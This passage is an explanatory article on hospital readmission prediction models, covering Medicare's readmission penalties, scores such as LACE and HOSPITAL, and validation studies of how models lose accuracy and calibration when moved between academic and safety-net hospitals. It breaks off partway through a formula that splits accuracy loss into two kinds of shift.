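# Hospital readmission prediction models and their transfer between academic and safety-net hospitals

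## Readmission models and the two kinds of hospital

A hospital readmission prediction model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a patient is to be back in hospital soon after discharge, usually within 30 days in the United States. Hospitals use the estimates to choose which patients get extra help after they go home, such as a phone call from a nurse or an early clinic visit, because few hospitals have the staff to help everyone. Many of the models come from academic hospitals, which have researchers and large stores of data. Safety-net hospitals, which treat patients whether or not they can pay, may want to use these models too. Patients, care and records can differ between the two kinds of hospital, so the risk estimates can be wrong at a safety-net hospital, and the extra help may go to the wrong patients.

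### Readmissions and Medicare's penalties

Most US hospitals count readmissions roughly as Medicare does. Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it, and the agency's guide to its readmission penalties, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, defines a readmission as an unplanned return to an acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge from the first stay, called the index admission. The return can be to a different hospital and for a different reason. For example, an unplanned return with a broken hip three weeks after a pneumonia discharge counts as a readmission, but a scheduled return for chemotherapy does not.

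Since October 2012, CMS has cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. The program covers patients treated for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and patients who had coronary bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement. For each of these six groups, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio. It divides the number of readmissions a regression model predicts for the hospital, given its patients and its own past results, by the number the model predicts for an average hospital treating the same patients. A ratio of 1.06 means about 6% more readmissions than an average hospital would have had.

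Through fiscal year 2018, a hospital could lose money for any ratio above 1.0. Congress told CMS to compare hospitals with others that treat a similar share of poor patients. The new method, described in CMS's *New Stratified Methodology Hospital-Level Impact File User Guide* (2017), took effect in fiscal 2019. CMS sorts hospitals into five equal groups by their share of "dual-eligible" stays, which are Medicare stays by patients who also have full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A hospital's threshold is now the median ratio of its group instead of 1.0.

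Suppose heart failure accounts for 8% of a hospital's base Medicare payments, its heart failure ratio is 1.06, and the median in its group is 1.01. The excess of 0.05, multiplied by 8%, gives a cut of 0.4%. CMS adds up these cuts across the six conditions, leaving out any condition where the hospital is below the median or has fewer than 25 eligible discharges. It scales the result so that Medicare saves the same total as under the previous method, and caps the cut at 3%. The cut applies to all of the hospital's traditional Medicare stays that year, whatever the diagnosis. Patients' poverty is not part of the ratio and affects the cut only through the choice of comparison hospitals.

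On any one condition, about half the hospitals in each group lie above the median, so with six conditions most hospitals will be above it at least once. This largely explains why so many are penalized. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, the professional association for hospital finance staff, gives an estimate of 2,358 penalized hospitals out of 2,832 eligible ones for fiscal 2027, or 83%. The penalties are modest, totaling 0.48% of those hospitals' payments, which would be about $240,000 for a hospital with $50 million in such payments.

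Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* that 21.8% of hospitals would lose nothing in fiscal 2026 and 8.1% would lose 1% or more. The two years' figures may not use the same denominator, so the apparent rise in penalized hospitals, from 78% to 83%, could be partly due to that difference. The average cut was 0.33% in the group with the most dual-eligible patients and 0.35% in the group with the fewest. On these averages, the program no longer penalizes safety-net hospitals most, though people who work in them often complain that it does.

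The data behind the penalties changed between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. For fiscal 2026, CMS used three years of discharges, July 2021 to June 2024, and counted only patients in traditional Medicare. RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals* reports that, starting in fiscal 2027, the measures also include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Medicare patients choose, and the period shrinks to two years. Under the regulation in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), that period moves forward by one year every year. KHA, the Kansas Hospital Association, adds that CMS counts Medicare Advantage patients when measuring a hospital's performance but leaves their payment data out of the penalty calculation.

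Adding them could change penalties considerably. The University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* describes an analysis in which their absence shifted nearly $300 million a year in penalties, more than half the total. The new rule starts in fiscal 2027, although the university expected it to take several years to affect penalties. HFMA reports that sepsis will also join the list of conditions, with penalties from fiscal 2030.

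Medicare's penalties for excess readmissions give hospitals a reason to predict which patients will be readmitted. But the penalties cover only six groups of mostly older patients, while prediction models in daily use often score every adult inpatient. A hospital could therefore help many of its high-risk patients and see little change in its penalty.

### From the record to the phone call

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and doctors admit her with heart failure. She also has uncomplicated diabetes, and this is her third emergency visit in six months. During her six-day stay, staff add diagnoses, blood results, drug orders and notes to her electronic health record. Software extracts a fixed list of items from that record, such as her age and number of earlier admissions, and fills in missing values by a preset rule. The model uses these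 items to estimate her chance of readmission at, say, 28%.

Her score is above the hospital's cut-off of 20%, so a flag appears in her chart. Her doctor sees it before discharge and places a high-priority referral, which is how Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital has used its scores for heart failure patients. Two days after she gets home, a nurse calls, asks whether she has her tablets and is weighing herself every morning, and books a clinic visit for that week.

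The score helps her only if somebody acts on it, and it has to be ready in time for the call. A model that needs the final billing codes will produce it too late, which rules out some otherwise sound models.

### How the models work

The simplest models are point scores that a nurse can work out on paper. LACE is named for the four factors it scores: length of stay, acuity of admission (whether the patient came in as an emergency), comorbidities (other illnesses), and emergency department visits in the previous six months. The woman above gets 4 points for six days in hospital, 3 for the emergency admission, 3 for heart failure and uncomplicated diabetes, and 2 for her two earlier emergency visits. Her total is 12 out of 19, and hospitals commonly treat 10 or more as high risk. LACE is designed to predict death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, a slightly wider target than readmission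 alone.

HOSPITAL is a similar score that uses seven variables, including hemoglobin and sodium levels at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, and the number of admissions in the past year. Its developers designed it to predict readmissions that better care might have avoided. In their review, *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, Wang and Zhu (2021) rate such scores high on transparency and low on accuracy.

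Medicare's models are regressions whose purpose is to grade hospitals. They use insurance claims, as the Quality Reporting Center, a CMS support contractor, explains; a separate hospital-wide measure, which plays no part in the penalties, adds data from health records. The form is a hierarchical logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's probability of readmission, each x is a risk factor such as age or a diagnosis, each b is the weight of that factor, and a is a term that differs from hospital to hospital. CMS calculates the "predicted" number in the excess readmission ratio by adding up the probabilities for a hospital's patients, using that hospital's own a. It calculates the "expected" number the same way, but with the average a. The method pulls a small hospital's a toward the average, because a few dozen patients are weak evidence about how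 good a hospital is. Unlike most patient-level scores, the model explicitly allows two patients with the same recorded risk factors to have different risks because they were in different hospitals.

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, includes a readmission model in its software, so hospitals can use it without building their own. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025), an account of the San Francisco hospital's work, describes the second version of that model as a random forest with 70 inputs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Trees can pick up combinations that a point score misses, such as a low sodium level that matters mainly in patients with heart failure. None of the 70 inputs described patients' social circumstances.

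Other models use much more of the record. Some are neural networks that take in a patient's whole sequence of visits, test results and prescriptions. According to Wang and Zhu, these are highly accurate but need a lot of data and take a long time to train. Others are language models, which take the free text of clinical notes as input. NYU Langone Health, an academic health system in New York, published one called NYUTron in 2023. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in the health system's own notes, then to predict readmission using discharge notes with known outcomes. Researchers have also given patient records to general-purpose chat models and prompted them for a readmission risk. This doesn't guarantee that 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% will be readmitted.

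### Academic and safety-net hospitals

An academic hospital is tied to a medical school. It usually has research staff, and it takes complicated cases referred by other hospitals. Researchers tend to identify these hospitals in data by membership in the national council of teaching hospitals or by the number of trainee doctors per bed. A common threshold for a "major" teaching hospital is one trainee for every four beds.

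*Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net* defines a safety-net health system as one that, by legal obligation or mission, cares for people regardless of insurance or ability to pay. National databases don't record a hospital's mission, so researchers use proxies. One is the dual-eligible share, which CMS already calculates for the penalties. Another is the amount of uncompensated care a hospital provides. The files on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) include the factor Medicare uses to divide its uncompensated-care money among hospitals. Public ownership and the share of patients on Medicaid are also common proxies.

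These markers do not all identify the same hospitals. The dual-eligible share counts only people on Medicare, so a county hospital that treats many uninsured 40-year-olds can have an unremarkable share, while a small rural hospital with many poor elderly patients falls in the top group. That group is defined as the top fifth of hospitals, regardless of how many consider themselves safety-net hospitals.

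A hospital can also be both academic and safety-net. Zuckerberg San Francisco General is an academic hospital and an urban county hospital with a safety-net mission. Its doctors teach and publish, and many of its patients are poor. Readers of a study that moves a model "from an academic to a safety-net hospital" therefore need to know whether the model moved between two teaching hospitals with similar staff and very different patients, or from a research center to a hospital with no trainees.

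### Judging a model on 1,000 discharges

Suppose researchers train a model at one hospital (the source hospital) and a second hospital (the target hospital) wants to use it. The numbers in this example are invented. Each hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and the model gives every patient one of four risks, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Readmitted at the source hospital | Readmitted at the target hospital |
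|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 15 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 150 | 225 |

At the source hospital, 150 of every 1,000 discharged patients come back, a base rate of 15%. The model is perfectly calibrated there, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens. Of the 300 patients given a risk of 20%, for example, exactly 60 return.

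The hospital now flags every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or above, which is 400 patients, of whom 100 return. Sensitivity is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged, so it is 100 out of 150, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who return, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. If the hospital can make only 100 phone calls and flags just the patients given a risk of 40%, positive predictive value rises to 40% and sensitivity falls to 27%. The model is the same in both cases, so a sensitivity figure means little without the cut-off used.

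The AUC ("area under the curve", also called the c-statistic) is the chance that a randomly chosen readmitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, with a tie counting as half. It does not depend on a cut-off. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. The AUC at the source hospital is 0.70, and Wang and Zhu give about 0.7 as the normal level for readmission models.

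At the target hospital, patients with the same predictions have 225 readmissions. The model ranks patients as well as before, or slightly better, with an AUC of 0.72. Sensitivity at the 20% cut-off is still 67%, and positive predictive value has risen to 37.5% only because the base rate is higher. Yet every predicted risk is wrong, which the AUC alone would not show. Patients given a risk of 20% return 30% of the time, and those given 40% return 60% of the time. If the hospital calls everyone whose predicted risk is at least 25%, it will call the 100 patients given 40% but miss the 300 given 20%, who account for 90 of the 225 readmissions.

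*Electronic medical record-based multicondition models* compared a model built on health records with Medicare's hospital-wide regression, which is used to grade hospitals, in 16,937 patients. Medicare's regression separated individual patients by risk rather poorly, with an AUC of 0.61 compared with 0.68 for the record-based model. Its average predicted risk ranged only from 9.6% in the lowest-risk tenth of patients to 20.3% in the highest-risk tenth, while the record-based model's ranged from 5.9% to 30.7%.

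*Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net* reports an AUC of 0.72, a sensitivity of 79.7% and a positive predictive value of 21.3% for Epic's model. If 15% of patients were readmitted, the model would flag about 560 of every 1,000 patients to catch 120 of the 150 who return. That is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that the model had high specificity, meaning that it rarely flagged patients who stayed out of hospital. The figures presumably describe a wider group of inpatients than the hospital's heart failure patients. About a quarter of those patients were returning within 30 days, so a flag that was right 21% of the time would be worse than picking among them at random.

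Very high AUCs are also suspect. Wang and Zhu cite a study that reached 0.974 after adding synthetic readmitted patients to a public dataset. Near-copies of the training patients may have ended up in the test data and raised the AUC. This is unconfirmed, but it is more likely than Wang and Zhu's suggestion that the AUC was high because the data were relatively balanced. Only 11.2% of the patients in that dataset were readmitted, and a higher readmission rate does not by itself raise the AUC.

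The target hospital in the table has an outcome shift, meaning that patients with the same recorded inputs have a different risk there than at the source hospital. This may be because more of them have nowhere stable to live, or because the nearest clinic has a two-month wait. Covariate shift is a change in how common each kind of patient is. If a hospital had more patients in the bottom rows of the table, but patients in each row still returned at the predicted rate, it would have a covariate shift and no outcome shift. Its readmission rate would be higher than the source hospital's, and the predicted risks would still be right. Real moves between hospitals probably involve both shifts. Either one can explain a higher readmission rate at the target hospital, so the hospital cannot tell from the rate alone whether the model's risks need correcting.

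## How much performance changes from one hospital to another

An external validation tests an unchanged model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Researchers compare the AUC there with the AUC at the source hospital, and some also check calibration. They rarely identify the target as a safety-net hospital, so most of the evidence comes from models moved between other kinds of hospital. Some of the evidence comes from studies of children or of outcomes other than readmission.

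### Losses at home and losses elsewhere

The largest recent test, *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (Carroll, Hall and colleagues, 2025), applied three models built at one children's hospital to patients at 47 others. One model is for infants under six months, one is for older children who had been in hospital during the previous six months, and one is for older children who had not. Each uses only four to seven inputs, such as length of stay and diagnosis group. Unlike the usual readmission outcome, the one used here includes planned returns and counts only returns to the same hospital.

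The researchers estimated the models' weights from 45,682 discharges at the source hospital in 2016–2018. They then applied the models to 2019 discharges, 16,330 from the same hospital and 835,169 from the other hospitals. For older children without a recent stay, the AUC was 0.76 in the training years, 0.65 at the source hospital in 2019, and a median of 0.64 at the other hospitals. The corresponding figures were 0.84, 0.73 and 0.73 for older children with a recent stay, and 0.79, 0.67 and 0.65 for infants.

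Performance at the other hospitals was 0.11 to 0.14 lower than at the source hospital in the training years, but at most 0.02 lower than at the source hospital in the same year. Nearly all of the loss therefore occurred at the source hospital before the transfer, and a comparison with the training years alone would wrongly attribute all of it to the transfer.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that changes in circulating viruses may have contributed to the fall in AUC at the original hospital. That seems too small a cause for a drop of 0.11 or more in all three models, in a year when the hospital's readmission rates barely changed. A more likely explanation is that the first AUCs were too high. The researchers calculated them on the same discharges they used to set the models' weights, and the models include a separate term for each patient, which can capture a child's own history of readmission.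 If the predictions behind the first AUCs included those terms, the AUCs would overstate how well the models work for new patients, who have no such history.

Performance typically fell only slightly when the models moved to new hospitals, but it varied widely from one hospital to another. The infant model's AUC ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.74, and the AUC of the model for children with a recent stay ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. This second model did best at hospitals with many frequent users. In the third of hospitals where its AUC was highest, 33.8% of patients had at least four earlier visits, compared with 28.4% in the third where it was lowest.

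Older results for adults also show a loss over time. Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues, in *Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score*, followed a score that the Cleveland Clinic built from its own 2015 admissions. The AUC fell from 0.723 on patients from early 2016 to 0.688 across 600,872 discharges from 2017 to 2020, after the clinic put the score into daily use. Staff had changed some input definitions to suit the record software, which may explain part of the drop. The AUC varied little across the 11 hospitals, from 0.676 to 0.702, but this was not strictly an external validation because the clinic had built the score on data from its whole system.

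Matheny, Ricket and colleagues (2021), in *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk*, cite a sharper example, in which the AUC of a model for heart attack patients dropped from 0.76 to 0.66 on patients from a different period. Even the hospital that produced a published AUC may therefore be unable to match it. To measure how much performance a model loses when it moves to another hospital, researchers need results from both hospitals on patients who weren't used to develop the model, ideally from the same year.

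### Correcting for a different mix of patients

If a model does worse elsewhere only because the mix of patients is different, a standard remedy is to retrain it at the source hospital, giving more weight to the patients who resemble those at the target. Ren, Yoon and colleagues tested this remedy in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025), using about 51,000 stays by adults under 66 at four academic hospitals in Boston. The hospitals belong to one health system and share a database, which ought to make transfer easy. Even so, the share of stays followed by another admission within 30 days, planned or not, ranged from 21% at Faulkner Hospital to 43% at Massachusetts General.

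The researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest at each of the four hospitals, using age, sex, race, length of stay and four groups of diagnoses as inputs. They then tested every model at all four. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is high only when both are high. The F1 score averaged 0.661 when a model was tested at the hospital where it was trained and 0.616 when it was tested at another.

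These values look too high to be ordinary F1 scores. Flagging every patient at Faulkner would give an F1 score of 0.35, and the model's AUC there was below 0.6, a level at which F1 would normally be only slightly higher. The fall of 0.045 is therefore better evidence that accuracy dropped than of the size of the drop.

According to the fitted weights, ten extra days in hospital were associated with about 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and about 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. No single weight for length of stay can therefore be right at both hospitals.

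To apply the remedy, Ren and colleagues merged the records of two hospitals and estimated, from a patient's inputs, the probability p that the patient came from the target. Each patient at the source hospital then received this weight in training:

weight = p / (1 − p)

A patient with a 75% chance of coming from the target hospital gets a weight of 3, and one with a 25% chance gets a weight of one third. This weighting corrects for covariate shift, but it assumes that patients with identical inputs have the same risk at both hospitals. The AUCs and F1 scores hardly improved, and some got worse. Adding insurance type and three measures of local income and education did not make the weighting more effective.

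An outcome shift would produce this result, and the contradictory weights for length of stay suggest one occurred. However, the models were poor to begin with. The regression's AUC exceeded 0.6 only at Massachusetts General, so there was little accuracy to recover at the other three hospitals. Reweighting might do more for a model with better inputs. The study does show that sharing an owner, a city and a database is not enough for a model to transfer between hospitals.

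### Some hospitals are easier to predict

Ren and colleagues also found that a random forest trained at McLean Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, performed better at Massachusetts General than at McLean. Its AUC was only about 0.6 at McLean, but at Massachusetts General it ranked patients almost as well as that hospital's own random forest, which had an AUC of 0.736. Massachusetts General's patients were easier to rank, largely because length of stay was a much stronger predictor there.

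A change in a model's AUC between hospitals depends partly on the patients at each hospital. If a model is moved to a hospital where nearly everyone is old and has several illnesses, its AUC can fall even if its weights are still right, because the patients differ less from each other. Comparing the moved model with one trained at the target hospital avoids this problem, but few validation studies do so.

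If a model trained at hospital A performs well at hospital B, that is little evidence that a model trained at B will perform well at A. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested models trained at each of ten US hospitals on patients from the other nine. Their models predicted death in intensive care, so the sizes of the changes in performance may not carry over to readmission. Each hospital supplied 1,631 stays, and every model was a logistic regression on the same 14 inputs, so sample size and method did not vary.

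AUC fell by a median of 0.018 when models moved to another hospital. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so many models had a higher AUC at the new hospital. Models from the hospital with the most patients lost a median of 0.087. Having many patients evidently does not make a hospital a good source of training data, at least when each hospital contributes the same number of patients.

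### When the inputs do not carry over

Sometimes the target hospital lacks data that a model uses as input. Matheny and colleagues trained models on 6,163 heart attack patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and tested them on 4,024 at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, a referral hospital in New Hampshire. They used state and Medicare records to track readmissions to other hospitals, which many studies fail to do. Some inputs available at Vanderbilt were unavailable at Dartmouth, even though both hospitals had converted their records to a shared format and the researchers used the same definitions and code at each.

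The researchers tested five types of model, which had AUCs between 0.686 and 0.704 on Vanderbilt patients held back from training and between 0.558 and 0.655 at Dartmouth. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had the highest AUC at Vanderbilt, but it fell from 0.704 to 0.606 at Dartmouth. Elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak inputs, fell only from 0.695 to 0.655 and had the highest AUC at Dartmouth. Choosing the model with the best published AUC would therefore have given Dartmouth a worse model than elastic net.

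These results don't show that elastic net transfers well between hospitals. Its 95% confidence interval at Dartmouth ran from 0.555 to 0.760, and ridge regression, a closely related method, lost more performance than any other model. All five models performed worse, but they used the same patients and had the same missing inputs, so the five declines count as one piece of evidence.

Epic's readmission model lost less performance, even though it was moved farther, from US hospitals to a Swiss one. In *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*, Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) tested its first version on at least 23,116 records from the Lucerne Cantonal Hospital. That version was a regression with 27 inputs, unlike the later random forest with 70, and Epic had trained it on more than 275,000 stays at 26 US hospitals, including three large academic centers. The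 Swiss researchers had to adapt many of the inputs to local records, and they counted only urgent returns to the same hospital. The AUC was 0.692, at the bottom of the 0.69 to 0.74 range in Epic's own tests.

Hwang and colleagues also tested LACE+, an extended version of LACE from Ontario. Its AUC for urgent readmission was 0.743 in Canada and 0.703 in Lucerne. A Swiss model called SQLape, whose training data had included Lucerne, reached 0.705. They cautiously suggest that the complexity of Epic's model made it less portable. The evidence for this is thin, since the three models' AUCs in Lucerne were within 0.013 of each other and the AUC of LACE+ fell about as much as that of Epic's model, or more.

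### What happens to the predicted risks

Calibration often gets worse when a model is used at a new hospital, even if the AUC does not fall. Researchers commonly check calibration by comparing predicted and actual risks on the log-odds scale, which gives an intercept and a slope. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept usually means the predictions are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low predictions too low.

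Carroll and colleagues called a model adequately calibrated at a hospital if neither number differed significantly from its ideal value. The model for children with a recent stay passed at only 3 of the 47 hospitals, and each of the other two passed at 9. With several thousand discharges per hospital, this test can detect errors too small to affect care, so the number of failures exaggerates the practical problem. But the plots for individual hospitals also show large errors. Some hospitals had more readmissions than the model predicted and others had fewer, so a single correction from the source hospital would not have fixed them all.

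The Cleveland Clinic's score overestimated risk for the highest-risk patients at most of the 11 hospitals. At one hospital, which had the lowest readmission rate in the system (12.6%, compared with 15.9% overall), it moderately overestimated risk for patients in general. The AUC there was 0.691, slightly above the figure for the whole system, so checking the AUC alone would not have revealed the overestimation.

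A small Dutch study shows that similar readmission rates don't guarantee similar model performance either. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Wierda and colleagues (2026) built a model from 366 patients at a large urban teaching hospital and tested it on 127 at a regional hospital. The patients had received intravenous diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, as outpatients. The outcome was a hospital stay for heart failure within 30 days, which for many patients was not a readmission. About 24% of patients at the teaching hospital and 23% at the regional one were hospitalized.

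Despite these nearly equal rates, the predictions at the regional hospital were too high, with a calibration intercept of −0.53 and a slope of 0.81. Patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of roughly 20% to 23%, depending on how the researchers calculated the intercept.

The AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but only 29 of the 127 patients had the outcome. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.77 for the 0.65. This interval includes the original 0.73, so the result is consistent with anything from no loss of ranking accuracy to a large loss.

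Other calibration checks are less informative. In Lucerne, all three models failed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers of readmissions in groups of patients. With more than 20,000 records, even a modest mismatch would cause a model to fail, and the test does not show the size or direction of the errors. Matheny and colleagues measured the share of predictions that were statistically compatible with perfect calibration. For their best-calibrated type of model, this share fell from 32% at Vanderbilt to 17% at Dartmouth, so most predictions were already miscalibrated at Vanderbilt, where the models were developed.

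### Models that traveled well

The HOSPITAL score provides the best evidence that a readmission model can keep its accuracy across hospitals. In *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* (2016), Donzé, Williams and colleagues tested it on 117,065 discharges from seven university and two community hospitals in four countries. The AUC was 0.72 overall and in the United States, 0.78 in Canada, and 0.68 in both Israel and Switzerland. Researchers have validated the score in nearly 200,000 patients at 16 hospitals in five countries, according to the 2023 trial protocol *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*.

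The score predicted readmissions that an algorithm classed as potentially avoidable, which followed 9.7% of discharges. A hospital that wants to predict all unplanned readmissions cannot assume it will get the same AUC. Most hospitals record the score's seven inputs in much the same way, which probably helped the score transfer between hospitals.

Donzé and colleagues also report excellent calibration, but this is less convincing. They sorted patients into three risk groups, and the predicted readmission rates matched the observed rates of 5.8%, 11.9% and 22.8% to a tenth of a percentage point. A model developed elsewhere would hardly ever be that accurate. The predictions appear to come from a regression fitted to the same 117,065 discharges, with a separate term for each hospital, which would make the predicted and observed rates match almost automatically. A fairer comparison is with the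 rough risks from the original study, which were 5%, 10% and 20%. These were slightly too low in every group, which is still a good result.

A model with few, simple inputs can still perform poorly in external validation. The PAR-Risk Score uses 12 items to predict potentially avoidable readmissions. In the 2021 paper *External validation of the PAR-Risk Score*, its AUC was only 0.605 among 5,985 patients at a Swiss teaching hospital.

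Training on several hospitals may help more. When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four US regions and moved their intensive care models between regions, the median loss of AUC shrank from 0.018 to 0.001, and the median calibration slope rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Part of this improvement could come from larger samples, as the regional models were trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631. The tests also used patients from a whole region, where errors at different hospitals can cancel out, so a regional model might not perform as well at a single hospital.

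*Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined when patients return, using 617,841 discharges from 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals. For 30-day readmission, the AUC was 0.796 at those hospitals and 0.781 in what the researchers call an external cohort, a public database with 267,491 discharges. Predicted risks closely matched observed rates in both. However, the study did not test whether a model transfers between hospitals. The two sets of records contained different inputs, so the researchers trained a new model on the external data. The similar results suggest that the same method works at two places with plenty of local data, but they are not evidence that the Mayo Clinic's model would work elsewhere.

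### The results side by side

The table leaves out the Mayo Clinic study because it didn't transfer a model from one hospital to another. The results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because the hospitals' patients and software, and in some cases the models themselves, have since changed. "Home" means the source hospital or, for models with more than one, the developers' own test data.

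| Study | Move | AUC at home | AUC after the move | Predicted risks after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2025 | One children's hospital to 47 others | 0.65, 0.73 and 0.67 in the same year (0.76, 0.84 and 0.79 in training) | Medians of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.65 | Adequate at 3 to 9 of the 47 hospitals, depending on the model |
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | Among four academic hospitals, psychiatric patients | Regression: 0.68 at one hospital, below 0.6 at three | Generally lower, except at the first of these | Not reported |
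| van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues, 2026 | Teaching to regional hospital, heart failure outpatients | 0.73 | 0.65 | Too high |
| Misra-Hebert and colleagues, 2022 | Within one system that supplied the training data | 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.70 by hospital | Too high for high-risk patients |
| Singh and colleagues, 2022 | Among ten hospitals, deaths in intensive care | Varied | Median loss of 0.02 | Too extreme (median slope 0.85) |
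| Matheny and colleagues, 2021 | Vanderbilt to Dartmouth, heart attack patients | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.66 | Worse than at home |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2021 | 26 US hospitals to Lucerne, Epic's first version | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.69 | Failed the test, direction unclear |
| Donzé and colleagues, 2016 | HOSPITAL score at nine hospitals, avoidable readmissions | Not compared | 0.72 | Slightly too low against the original risks |

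A hospital that adopts a readmission model can expect a lower AUC than the published one. The drop in these studies ranges from almost nothing to 0.14. For a model with a published AUC of 0.70 to 0.75, it is reasonable to expect about 0.65 to 0.70. Much of the drop may come from an optimistic published figure or from the passage of time. Moving the model to a new hospital often accounts for 0.02 or less, although Dartmouth's results show that this part of the drop can be several times larger when inputs are missing.

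Calibration is harder to forecast. Errors were common, with some predictions too high and others too low, so a hospital cannot correct them in advance by, say, lowering every predicted risk by a fifth. It has to compare predictions with outcomes in its own patients.

None of these findings is specific to safety-net hospitals, mainly because the studies do not report results for them separately. In the pediatric test, public programs insured 54% of patients at the source hospital and 49% to 61% at the middle half of the other hospitals, so most of the other hospitals had a similar share of publicly insured children. One of the nine hospitals in the HOSPITAL study, Harborview in Seattle, is a county-owned safety-net hospital, but Donzé and colleagues give AUCs only by country. Zuckerberg San Francisco General had an AUC of 0.72 with the second version of Epic's model, which is no lower than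 the AUCs at other hospitals. This is mildly reassuring about how well the model ranks patients by risk, but AUC does not measure calibration.

Differences in patients' housing or access to clinics could shift outcomes and make calibration errors larger at safety-net hospitals. To test this, researchers would need to apply an academic hospital's model, unchanged, at a safety-net hospital and compare its predictions with the outcomes there.

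## One model moved from an academic to a safety-net hospital

Very few researchers have moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital and reported the result. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) report one such transfer, of a model for heart failure patients. (The 2022 study of deaths in intensive care, also with a Singh as first author, is a separate paper.) The 2025 paper mainly presents a statistical method for finding out why a model gets worse in a new place, and the readmission model is one of its examples. The paper describes this example briefly and leaves out several results that a hospital would want.

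The researchers trained the model on 22,403 records from the academic hospital and tested it on 7,468 other records from that hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. Within 30 days, 12.4% of patients at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital were readmitted. Accuracy, the share of patients the model classified correctly, was 6.1 percentage points lower at the safety-net hospital. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than one or two points in samples of this size. The training data included neither set of test records, so the comparison avoids the inflated starting figures that probably distorted the pediatric results.

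In a subgroup that makes up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's records, accuracy was 15.4 points lower, a much bigger loss than the average. If the subgroup were equally common at both hospitals, it would account for about 6.4 points (0.418 × 15.4), slightly more than the whole average loss, and accuracy for everybody else would have been about the same at both hospitals. This is only a rough estimate because Singh and colleagues don't give the subgroup's share at the academic hospital.

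The model has 27 inputs: 15 laboratory results, pulse, weight, age, several categories of sex and race, and the number of visits to the emergency department. It doesn't use diagnoses, earlier admissions or patients' circumstances, such as housing. The researchers found that the number of emergency visits accounts for about half of the inputs' total contribution to the predictions and hemoglobin for nearly a quarter, while no other input reaches 4%. An error in the number of emergency visits could therefore make the predictions much less accurate.

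### Splitting the loss into two parts

A model can make more errors at a target hospital because of covariate shift, outcome shift or both. Singh and colleagues use a formula that divides the increase between them. It needs these symbols:

- X stands for a patient's recorded inputs, and x for one particular set of values, such as a 71-year-old woman with three emergency visits and a hemoglobin of 11.
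- ℓ is the loss for one patient, which is 1 if the model classifies the patient wrongly and 0 if it is right.
- E₀ is an average over patients at the source hospital, and E₁ is an average over patients at the target hospital.
- Z₀(x) is the average loss at the source hospital among patients with inputs x, and Z₁(x) is the same thing at the target hospital.

The average of ℓ is the error rate, or 1 minus the accuracy. Averaging Z₀ over the source hospital's patients gives that hospital's error rate, so E₀[ℓ] = E₀[Z₀(X)]. In the same way, E₁[ℓ] = E₁[Z₁(X)]. The derivation then needs one hypothetical quantity, E₁[Z₀(X)]. This is the error rate the model would have on the target hospital's patients if they came back exactly as often as source patients with the same inputs. Adding it to the difference and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it separates the two kinds of shift:

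E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀(X)] − E₀[Z₀(X)]) + E₁[Z₁(X) − Z₀(X)]

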